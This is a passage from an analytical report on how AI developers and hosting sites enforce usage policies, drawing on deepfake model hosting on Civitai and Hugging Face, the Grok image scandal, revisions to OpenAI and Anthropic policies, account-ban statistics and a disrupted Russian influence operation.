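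Some of the supposed celebrities were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. A small group of users uploaded many of the models. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded a celebrity model, about half had uploaded only one, and one had uploaded 975.

Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 reasonably popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, Black Forest Labs' image generator, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from the names and descriptions that just over 2,000 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women. Fewer than 200 of these variants were on Hugging Face.

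The researchers made no images with the models, for ethical reasons, so they could not say how often people used them for sexual content. Creators had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2 per cent "nude". These tags probably understate how often people wanted the models for sexual content, because an explicit tag would have drawn attention to a breach of the site's rules.

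Hawkins and colleagues compared the models with the rules of the hosting sites rather than with the licences of Stable Diffusion and Flux. Civitai prohibited suggestive images of real people but allowed models that reproduced their likenesses, as long as the sample images were not suggestive. Hawkins and colleagues read Hugging Face's policy as banning content published without the consent of the people it represented. None of the models they examined there mentioned consent, so all of them probably broke the rule.

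Civitai's ban on photorealistic depictions of minors seemed to work much better. The study found no models designed to make them, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. This suggests that Civitai could enforce a rule when it tried. The site may still have hosted related content, since the researchers looked at models' public labels and not at what each model could produce.

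### Payment companies and Civitai

Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month by late 2024. Civitai's rule against sexual deepfakes had little effect, Maiberg (2025) explains in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, a report for the technology site 404 Media. People downloaded models from Civitai but made and posted the images elsewhere, so they never had to break the rule on the site itself.

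Civitai had tightened its rules under outside pressure before. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Civitai began blocking requests that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms on the day the outlet published an investigation of the site. In August 2024 it also banned paid requests, called "bounties", for depictions of real people.

Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They identified 323 requests for depictions of real people, 289 of them for women, and found that such requests continued after the ban. Civitai had a notice limiting these requests to non-sexual images, but it was missing from 14.4 per cent of the ordinary requests and 10 of the 24 explicit ones (41.7 per cent).

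Civitai's rules changed much faster in 2025. On 23 April it announced bans on several kinds of extreme sexual content. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai also stopped creators from earning money on depictions of real people and made such content harder to find. As the headline suggests, Civitai was responding to card payment companies.

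These concessions didn't satisfy Civitai's payment provider, which had cut the site off by 20 May. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments were due to stop on 23 May. On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones. The company called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the removal within the week.

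Civitai also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law against non-consensual intimate images that President Trump had signed that week. These laws may have influenced the decision, but they don't explain why Civitai acted so quickly. The US law's duties for platforms didn't take effect until 2026, whereas Civitai was within a day of losing its card payments.

Civitai also stood to lose far more money from losing card payments than from losing the celebrity models. Hawkins and colleagues calculated that the creators of all those models had received roughly $1,500 in tips. The models no doubt attracted visitors who spent money on other things, but without card payments Civitai couldn't sell new memberships or the currency that people use to generate images.

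Payment companies were once less strict. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported earlier that Stripe refused to serve the adult industry while handling payments for sites including Civitai. Like the sites it served, Stripe seems not to have consistently enforced its own rule.

Many of Civitai's users moved their models to a rival, Tensor.Art. In July, 404 Media (2025) reported that Tensor.Art was also restricting depictions of real celebrities, again because of payment processors. Civitai closed to visitors from the United Kingdom that month, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), which cites a list of sites that had shut or blocked access over the country's Online Safety Act.

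### Where the removed models went

Wagner and Cetinic's data showed that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used this data and found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of these deleted models to Hugging Face, mostly under names that didn't indicate what they were.

That is about a tenth of the deleted models. Others may have survived in places the reporter didn't search, but some were probably lost. Maiberg quotes a member of the archiving project who said that "many thousands" could not be backed up, and a prolific maker of deepfakes who complained of being badly affected. The ban seems to have made deepfakes harder to produce, at least for a time.

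Hugging Face didn't reply to 404 Media's questions about the models. Kamachee and colleagues cite evidence that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. It is also unclear which rule the models broke. 404 Media found nothing in Hugging Face's policy that explicitly forbade models of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues thought all such models probably violated it. The two sources quote slightly different wording, so they may have read different versions of the policy.

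More recent measurements show that removed models remain easy to get. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight sites for image models whose descriptions advertised uses that the sites prohibit or restrict, and had found 23,947 by 31 May 2026. Only 935 of these imitated real people, and most of the rest were for sexual content in general or for copyrighted characters. An archive site with no published content policy still offered access to 997 models that Civitai had removed.

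Wang and colleagues also traced the archive's growth to Civitai's rule changes. Nearly four fifths of the models in their sample that the archive added in April 2025 came from Civitai on the 24th, the day after Civitai announced its new restrictions.

The archive depends heavily on Hugging Face for storage. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to 424 accounts. Most of the repositories had no description, which makes them hard to spot on a site that relies on user reports. But two academics and a Microsoft researcher found them, and Hugging Face is large enough to review 424 accounts.

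In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts from a section of 4chan over 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes. They attributed 42.4 per cent of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family. Of the explicit models that users shared through one archive, 63 per cent had been deleted from their original site at least once.

About 56 per cent of the deepfakes depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5 per cent in earlier research. The earlier research covered a site that allowed only celebrities, so the difference may not mean that abusers have changed their targets. Civitai's ban was still limited, because the models it removed mostly imitated famous women, while much of the abuse on 4chan depicted people for whom nobody had ever shared a model.

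The ban may also have driven some people from Civitai to 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) suggests this as a possible explanation for a brief rise in the sharing of models and other resources on 4chan in July and August 2025. The link is uncertain because the rise came two months after the ban.

### Grok

xAI runs its chatbot, Grok, on its own servers and has built it into the social network X. It therefore could not claim that it has no control over what users do, whereas a developer of open-weight models can. In November 2025, Davidson and colleagues found that xAI's terms had rules on illegal activity and child safety.

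Late the following month, people began using Grok's image-editing feature on a large scale to make sexual images of others without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That estimate averages more than 11,000 an hour, well above the supposed peak, so the two figures are presumably based on different posts or different definitions of "sexualised".

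Even allowing for this, the scale was very large. The larger estimate is more than 120 times the number of deepfakes that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan over a longer period, although the 4chan count included only explicit material. A hosted model gives the developer more control than a downloadable one, but users don't have to find and run it themselves, so it can do more harm if the developer doesn't use that control.

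X first responded by warning its users. In early January, the company said that "Anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Like a usage policy, this treats the user as the one who breaks the rule, which is a strange position for a company that was making the images on its own servers and could have refused.

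Later that month Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X. Ofcom can fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. xAI promised to improve its safeguards, but in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform.

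In September Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. In mid-October, nine months after opening its Grok investigation, Ofcom was still publishing updates on it. Grok had produced millions of images in less than a fortnight, though nine months may not be slow by Ofcom's standards.

### Who could make a rule bind

Stability AI, the licensor, had the least power. It had influence over some of the companies that offered its models publicly, as Civitai's compliance showed, but not all of them. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models in their study available through two commercial services, which run them for customers. The operators of those services could refuse to host the models or could filter their output.

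A hosting site can do more, because it can delete the files and ban the people who upload them, but each site acts alone. Civitai's removals would have been more effective if Hugging Face had acted on the same list of models.

Payment companies got the quickest results. Within a month, their pressure moved Civitai from limiting models of real people to deleting them, whereas years of press coverage had led to smaller changes. But this pressure depends on the site needing card payments, so it does little against a forum where people swap files for free. A payment company may also care more about its reputation than about consent, and the companies' demands extended to fetish content that involved no real person.

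Regulators can act against a company like X, which is too large to disappear and too rich for a payment company to threaten easily. The Take It Down Act gives the US authorities some of this power. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request (Dupree, Hanlon and Laub, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now in Full Effect*, 2026). Platforms must also look for identical copies, though some of the requirements remain uncertain (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

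This removal duty applies to images, so it gives a victim no obvious way to have a model taken down. A model can produce any number of new images, none identical to the one the victim reported. The criminal penalties may still deter some people. A 4chan user quoted in *It Takes a Forum* said that one well-known creator avoided ordinary sharing sites "because he is American". The creator still shared models but had become harder to find.

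### Enforcement under pressure

The evidence here strongly supports prediction 3, that enforcement comes mainly after outsiders expose a violation. Civitai acted after press reports and then under pressure from payment companies, and xAI promised changes after a public scandal. The main exception is Civitai's blocking of models for child abuse material, though the evidence for this is the company's own figures. Hugging Face was slow to act even after outsiders told it where the models were.

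The evidence on Prediction 6, that enforcement doesn't measurably reduce the harm, is less clear. Deleted models remained available and people went on making deepfakes, which is consistent with the prediction. But nobody made comparable counts of the images before and after Civitai's ban. Complaints from deepfake makers suggest that the ban did some good, and there might have been more images in 2026 without it. Stability AI's licence fits the prediction less well than it seems to, because the company hardly enforced it.

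These cases also give some support to Prediction 1, since Stability AI applied a language model's list of bans to an image generator it couldn't monitor. They complicate Prediction 5, that rules give way when they become costly. Civitai rewrote its rules for commercial reasons, as the prediction suggests, but it made them stricter, because by May 2025 its permissive rules were the costly ones. Hugging Face's reliance on user reports gives modest support to Prediction 2, since academics found the files by searching. The cases do little to test Prediction 4, because none of these companies had to choose between enforcing a safety clause and enforcing a commercial one.

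## How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their usage policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have each rewritten their usage policies several times, and enough of the old text survives to compare versions. Prediction 5 is that developers rewrite or drop a clause when it becomes costly or stops winning approval. If that were the only reason for the revisions, the policies should mostly have loosened as the companies gained customers. Instead, both companies have removed some rules and added others, often in the same revision.

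### Anthropic's rules on politics, policing and high-risk decisions

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in September 2023, on 6 and 26 June 2024, in September 2025 and on 12 November 2026.

The rules on politics changed most. In 2023 Anthropic barred businesses from political campaigning and lobbying. The version of 6 June 2024 extended the ban to all users, forbidding them to "Promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Read literally, this stopped people from asking Claude for help with a letter to the local paper about a bus route. Anthropic relaxed the rule in September 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users had found the rule got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rules covered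 deception, election disruption and voter targeting. In 2026 Anthropic also dropped the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data".

Anthropic has reversed its approach to police use of its models. In 2023 it banned all law enforcement uses except a few by US agencies, such as office work and the search for missing persons. In June 2024 it extended these exceptions to police forces elsewhere. The current policy instead lists what police may not do, including predictive policing and decisions about whom to arrest. Anthropic said its 2025 rewording of these rules changed nothing in substance, but police uses that the policy doesn't mention, which were once forbidden, are now allowed.

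The 2023 policy also forbade businesses to automate decisions about credit, jobs and housing. From June 2024 businesses could use Claude for these decisions if a qualified professional reviewed them and the business disclosed the use of AI. The change may be smaller than it looks, since a decision that a professional reviews isn't fully automated. The same revision extended the review rule to insurance, exams and automated journalism. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* described the new categories as "More specific risk levels". In 2025 Anthropic limited the rule to output that reaches consumers.

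Anthropic's policies from 2023, June 2024 and 2026 all ban weapons work and "battlefield management", but none bans military use in general. The June 2024 version added a sentence, also in the 2026 policy, that allows Anthropic to adjust its restrictions in contracts with some governments. This let Anthropic serve such governments without rewriting its public rules, but it didn't prevent the company's later dispute with the Pentagon.

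### OpenAI's military clause

OpenAI's early rules were strict by today's standards. In February 2021, according to its changelog, the company "Clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators", tools that are now common.

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. In the changelog, OpenAI said only that it had made its policies "clearer" and more specific to each service, which does not adequately describe removing a ban. OpenAI told reporters that month that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools, and that the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

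The deletion fits Prediction 5 well, because the clause blocked work OpenAI wanted to do. There was also a reasonable case for narrowing the clause, because, like Meta's ban on military use of Llama, it did not distinguish fixing software from planning an attack.

By October 2025 OpenAI required customers to get its approval for national security or intelligence work, and the November 2026 version adds law enforcement. Approved customers must preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, "including the use of force", so OpenAI evidently expects some of them to face such decisions. In less than three years OpenAI has replaced a public ban with case-by-case permissions. Outsiders can read the principles behind these permissions, but the policy doesn't list who has received one.

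| Clause | How the text changed | Reason the developer gave | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use and weapons, OpenAI | January 2024: drops "military and warfare", keeps a weapons ban. By October 2025: national security work needs approval | 2024: clearer, more specific guidance | 2024: work with DARPA |
| Military use and weapons, Anthropic | 2023: short weapons ban. June 2024: exceptions for some governments. By November 2026: long section covering targeting software and armed drones | 2026: observed misuse | 2026: threat report |
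| Campaigning, Anthropic | 2023: ban for businesses. June 2024: ban for everyone. 2025: ban on deception and voter targeting only. 2026: no targeting ban | 2025: complaints from users | 2026: US midterm campaign |
| Campaigning, OpenAI | Same ban in 2025 and 2026 | No change to explain | No change to explain |
| Surveillance, Anthropic | 2023: ban on covert tracking. June 2024: adds emotion recognition and biometric sorting. By 2026: adds building surveillance tools | 2026: observed misuse | 2024: EU approval of the AI Act. 2026: threat report |
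| High-risk decisions, Anthropic | June 2024: human review for seven areas. 2025: only for consumer-facing output. 2026: eleven areas, plus machines that can injure people | 2025 and 2026: mainly clarification | 2025: wider use by businesses |
| Licensed advice, OpenAI | 2025: no tailored advice without a licensed professional. 2026: applies to people who build or offer tools | 2026: clarification | None known |
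| Intermediaries, OpenAI | 2022: stops registering apps. 2026: services that pass on direct access need approval | 2026: consistent safeguards | None known |

### Anthropic's November 2026 revision

The most far-reaching change is in the enforcement paragraph. The 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to act "If we learn that you have violated" the rules. The new one allows it to act "If we suspect that you may have violated" them. An investigator who sees an account probing a hospital's network can now cut it off without first confirming that the hospital hadn't hired the user to test its security. Honest customers whose work looks suspicious can therefore lose access too. OpenAI's policy lets the company withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary, but Anthropic's has no such qualifier.

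The new wording would also help Anthropic if a customer complained about a mistaken ban, and it is unclear from the text whether faster enforcement or legal protection mattered more. Rijo points out that the revision adds two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access. Anthropic's 2023 policy had also included warnings, but the June 2024 version left them out.

Anthropic now accepts in its policy that a filter may stop a legitimate request, and that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". The policy's two verification programmes adjust the filters for approved security and life-science researchers. This lets Anthropic consider who is asking, which is useful when a defender and a thief might ask the same question about a software flaw.

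A new section on deceptive campaigns forbids fake accounts, hidden sponsorship and networks of supposedly independent websites. It also forbids planting misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to find. For example, a mattress company may not use Claude to build a dozen review sites that pose as independent and all recommend its mattress so that chatbots will repeat the advice.

Publishers, meanwhile, can now post automatically generated news without having a professional review it first, because it is no longer on the high-risk list. The bans on disinformation still apply.

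Employers face more demanding rules. The 2025 revision had limited the review requirement to consumer-facing output, but the new list includes setting an employee's shifts or pay. Anthropic also added rules for machines that act without human approval and could hurt someone. A qualified person must be able to stop the machine, and something other than the model must enforce limits such as the machine's top speed. Unlike most clauses in a usage policy, these rules are specific enough for a safety inspector to check.

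Another new clause forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". It made the headline of Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026), but it probably affects far fewer customers than the employment rules.

### OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries

OpenAI published its own revision on 21 October 2026, effective 20 November. Any service that lets other people use OpenAI's models directly now needs the company's approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives the examples of model routers and AI gateways, which pass users' requests to models from several developers. An app that only uses a model for one of its own features, such as a travel site that summarises hotel reviews, doesn't need approval on that ground.

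Intermediaries weaken the main advantage of a hosted model. OpenAI may see thousands of users as a single customer, so it can't easily ban one of them without the intermediary's help. Approved services must therefore apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and enforce the rules consistently.

The rule partly reverses OpenAI's 2022 decision to stop requiring developers to register their apps. It restores review only for the businesses that make users hardest to see. OpenAI's stated reason, to keep safeguards consistent, is believable. But the same revision details how customers may not use OpenAI's models to train rivals, and an intermediary could hide such training too.

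OpenAI also narrowed its rule on professional advice. The 2025 version banned "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was involved. Baker Donelson told clients that this was essentially an attempt to limit liability and that the tools would keep answering legal and medical questions. The 2026 rule applies to people who build or offer such tools for others. This is closer to practice, since OpenAI had never stopped people from asking ChatGPT about medical problems such as a rash.

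### Whether the changes followed misuse

When developers tighten a policy, they usually say they have seen new kinds of abuse. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gives this reason for tightening the rules on influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, and cites a threat report published four weeks earlier.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) broadly supports the claim. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and has a chapter on each of the three subjects. The longest, at 40 pages, is on influence operations. The cases include systems for monitoring dissidents. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces, and the new policy explicitly forbids software for targeting weapons.

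However, Anthropic had already disrupted all of these operations under the old policy. It says that its rules already prohibited the fake accounts and fabricated news sites but were scattered across several sections. The misuse probably explains why those passages grew, but it doesn't show that the longer text will stop anyone. Putting the rules under one heading is unlikely to deter a government propaganda office, though clearer rules may help ordinary marketing firms that hadn't realised they were breaking them.

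In its 2025 revision, Anthropic added a section on cyberattacks and pointed to its threat report of March that year. But the June 2024 policy already banned malware and unauthorised access to computers, so here too misuse seems to have led Anthropic to add detail rather than a new prohibition.

Observed misuse is a poor explanation for the looser rules. Anthropic published figures on election-related use in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), six days after announcing that it would drop its ban on voter targeting. It analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002 per cent contained requests that broke its election rules. If that percentage applies to the whole sample, it comes to about five conversations, too few for a precise estimate. Since only 0.51 per cent of conversations were about elections or voting, roughly one in 250 of those broke the rules.

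That is still a low rate, but it is weak evidence about voter targeting. The analysis covered use of the consumer app, whereas a campaign consultancy writing a different message for each of a million voters would probably connect its own software to Claude. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that misuse "remained rare". The new policy took effect nine days after the vote, so these findings date from when the ban on targeting still applied. The 2028 campaigns will be the first national US campaigns to run entirely without the ban.

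### Wording taken from the law

Some of the tightening probably follows from new EU law. In June 2024 Anthropic banned systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, "trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs" or sexuality. The EU's AI Act, which EU governments had given final approval the month before, prohibits inferring the same characteristics and lists them in the same order.

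OpenAI's policy also forbids inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It bans predicting crime solely from someone's traits or profile too. Both rules closely follow the EU AI Act. According to the policy's changelog, OpenAI revised it on 29 January 2025 to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", four days before the Act's bans took effect.

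The shared wording is much stronger evidence than the dates, which alone would prove little because so much happens in AI that almost any revision comes soon after something relevant. The wording suggests that lawyers managing legal risk wrote at least these clauses, and it shows how two companies can arrive at similar rules without copying each other.

### Counting the changes

The following count covers the clearest changes and leaves out clauses that protect the developers' own business.

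| Revision | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2022 | None | App registration |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | None | Military use |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Political advocacy; emotion recognition and biometric sorting; more high-risk areas | Government contracts; police outside the US; sports betting |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Cyberattacks | Campaigning and lobbying; high-risk decisions between businesses |
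| Anthropic, November 2026 | Action on suspicion; planted sources; machines that can injure people | Voter targeting; automated news |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Police work; intermediaries; high-stakes actions as well as decisions | Licensed advice; exceptions for partners |
| Total | 10 | 11 |

Another reader could split or merge some of these changes and get a different total, so the difference between 10 and 11 isn't meaningful. The count also gives a change to the rules on sports betting the same weight as one to the rules on military use. Still, only a very selective count would show a steady loosening of the rules.

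Many of the changes that loosened the policies helped armed forces, police outside the US, publishers, campaigns and other customers who would pay for uses the old text forbade. Several of the changes that tightened them were aimed at hackers, propagandists and others whom neither company wants as customers. A developer loses little revenue by banning such people more explicitly.

Some of the new rules burden paying customers. Employers have to arrange human review, robot makers have to build in limits, and police forces need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also kept its ban on political campaigning through a midterm election year, when campaigns might have paid well for its help. Neither policy shows how much business the companies lose because of these rules.

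These changes therefore partly support Prediction 5. OpenAI's removal of the military ban and Anthropic's retreat from its ban on campaigning are good examples of a company dropping or weakening a clause that had become inconvenient, but the prediction doesn't account for the new burdens on customers. Anthropic's figures on election misuse are modest evidence against Prediction 2 (little inspection), because the company checked a large sample and published a violation rate. The check covered only one subject and one week, and no outsider verified the result.

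These revisions can't test Prediction 1, which concerns similar texts, because both companies host their models and can monitor them. They also can't test Predictions 3, 4 and 6, which depend on whom the developers act against and what happens afterwards, because policy texts don't record either.

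## Account bans and what companies disclose about them

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI also bans accounts, and publishes reports on some of the people behind them. These bans are the best evidence that developers of hosted models enforce their rules. A company that wanted a policy only for show would be unlikely to make this much effort. It is much harder to tell how many people break the rules without getting caught.

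### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's process starts with software that flags worrying conversations. The company explains in *Our commitment to community safety* that automated systems can detect a warning sign without identifying the user's intent. A question about how someone smuggled a gun into a school could come from a novelist, a frightened parent or a person planning an attack. Reviewers therefore look at the context and decide whether to dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or act on it.

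If the reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI tries to cut off the user's access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. In cases of possible violence, OpenAI also decides whether to tell the police, and it applies a stricter standard to this than to a ban.

Anthropic takes a similar approach, with warnings and suspensions as milder options than a ban. It says it combines automatic detection with reports from users in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the features of Claude that fall under the EU's law on online platforms.

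### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The series below starts with the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and a later update covers the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The last column counts items that Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that collects such reports and forwards them to the police.

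| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals | Items reported to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 421 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 613 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 5,005 |

The number of bans fell by more than a third and then doubled. Anthropic doesn't explain the changes or break the bans down by rule. It may also have counted more kinds of ban in the latest period. It mentioned only violations of its usage policy with the first two totals, but added its terms of service and list of supported countries with the third. Some of the 1.45 million bans may therefore be only for using Claude from an unsupported country.

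An account is not a person, either. If one spammer opens 10,000 accounts and Anthropic closes them all, the total rises by 10,000.

### What the appeal rate can't show

In the latest period Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about 3.3 per cent of appeals. These figures don't show that nearly 97 per cent of Anthropic's bans are correct.

Anthropic received only about 3.6 appeals for every 100 bans. If it was wrong as often about users who didn't appeal as about those who did, it wrongly banned about 47,000 accounts in six months and restored 1,700 of them. The true number of mistakes could be far lower, because spammers who know why they were banned have little reason to appeal. It could also be higher if many honest users give up and go to a competitor.

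Anthropic also judges the appeals against its own decisions. Social media users in the EU can take some disputes to an outside body instead. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that it disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the cases where it could review the content. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 3.3 per cent, since people probably take only their strongest complaints to an outside body, and judging a post is a different task from judging an account. But the gap is still a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to check a sample of its bans.

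The appeal rate also doesn't measure the violations that Anthropic missed. A company that banned only the most blatant offenders would lose very few appeals while letting nearly all the others keep their accounts.

OpenAI provides less information. Its main page of figures, *Trust & transparency*, has no total for bans or appeals, although it links to separate reports under the EU's platform law. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a banned user quotes the support team as saying it couldn't reopen a final decision, even for an appeal reviewed "before a broader fix was in place". This is one person's report, but if it's accurate, some people may have lost their accounts because of a fault that OpenAI later repaired.

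### Reports of child abuse material

OpenAI publishes figures on child abuse material. In the first half of 2026, it made 126,597 reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline, covering 126,226 pieces of content. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports from all companies and the public in 2025, according to its report *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

These reports are strong evidence that OpenAI acts on this rule, but they don't show how many users broke it. OpenAI explains in its guide to the early 2025 figures that it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes follow-up reports.

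A rise in reports does not necessarily mean more abuse. According to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a company's count can also rise because it has changed its automated moderation or its criteria for reporting. Anthropic's count rose eightfold between the first and second halves of 2025. In the first half, Anthropic described a system that compared uploads with known abuse images. By the second half, it had added classifiers, programs that can also recognise material nobody has catalogued. Better detection seems a much more likely explanation for the increase than an eightfold rise in abuse.

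Developers are least likely to decouple policy from practice on child exploitation, because US law requires them to report apparent cases. A developer that ignored its own ban on spam would break no such law. So we can't use reports to NCMEC to judge how hard a developer works to enforce the rest of its policy.

### The violations nobody counts

The number of bans depends on how many people break the rules and how many of them the developer catches. Anthropic would have banned 1.45 million accounts whether it had caught nine in ten of about 1.6 million violators or one in ten of 14.5 million. The policy would be working very well in the first case, but most violators would be escaping a ban in the second.

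Telling these cases apart would require reviewing a random sample of conversations, including ones no filter had flagged. Anthropic did something close to this for election misuse. Measuring rare violations takes very large samples, and reading ordinary people's chats intrudes on their privacy. Neither problem seems serious enough to rule out occasional estimates of how common fraud or hacking is.

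Researchers who compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies on what they disclose, have pressed for more information about enforcement since 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored companies on whether they disclosed how they enforced their usage policies, gave users a reason when acting against them, and allowed appeals. Klyman noted that only 3 of the 10 companies disclosed how they enforced their policies. In 2024, several companies explained their enforcement in reports to the index's researchers.

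*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) proposed that AI developers publish regular reports modelled on those of social media platforms, which include figures on takedowns and policy enforcement. Anthropic's half-yearly totals are a limited version of such a report.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. One covers how a company enforces its acceptable use policy, and a new one covers whether it discloses enforcement statistics. To make room, the researchers removed the indicators on reasons and appeals. The new indicator is more useful for judging whether policies work, though banned users might prefer the old ones. It covers only whether statistics are public, so it doesn't directly test whether they would show how often users break the rules.

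Companies' average score for overall transparency rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The fall probably exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the researchers made several others stricter. Fewer companies also submitted their own reports (seven, down from 14 the year before), and Anthropic was among those that didn't. But Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to, which a harder test can't explain.

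They noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the table. Their explanation is that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Meyer and Rowan would expect something similar of organisations that disclose information to win approval.

Outsiders can examine a small part of a hosted service without the developer's help, such as custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose and can share. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) cites work by Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) on automatically evaluating whether custom GPTs comply with policy. Researchers can send test questions to a public chatbot this way but can't see what other people ask it, so the method measures what the chatbot will do, not how often people misuse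 it.

### A fake think tank

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports describing selected groups of users they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a romance scam that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts, probably from China.

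These reports give much more detail than the number of accounts banned. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, OpenAI describes a group of accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with an address in Israel. The institute's website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and presented an Australian professor of food science as an authority on migration. It also published a "sovereignty index" that was favourable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles that the site attributed to its experts, and 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

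OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the operators used VPNs, services that hide a user's location. They wrote their prompts in Russian and asked ChatGPT for posts and comments, mostly in English, that showed no sign of being written by a Russian speaker. OpenAI began by investigating AI-generated posts on social media and traced them to the institute.

This is good evidence that OpenAI does more than wait for complaints, because as far as the company knew, nobody had reported the operation before. Readers can also check much of the case themselves by comparing the institute's articles with the originals.

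The case is weaker evidence that the ban reduced any harm. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to advertise the website. OpenAI's models hadn't written the articles or the country reports, so the operators could keep the site running without ChatGPT. Most of their posts got few views, although their Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI judged the immediate impact to be limited, but the audience was already small before the ban, so the ban doesn't explain the limited impact. Publishing the report may have damaged the operation more than closing the accounts did, because a fake think tank is much less useful once people know it's fake.

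OpenAI doesn't disclose how many accounts it banned or how long they had been active, so we can't tell how quickly it caught the group. The website dates from February 2025, a year and a half before the report, but the operators may have started using ChatGPT much later.

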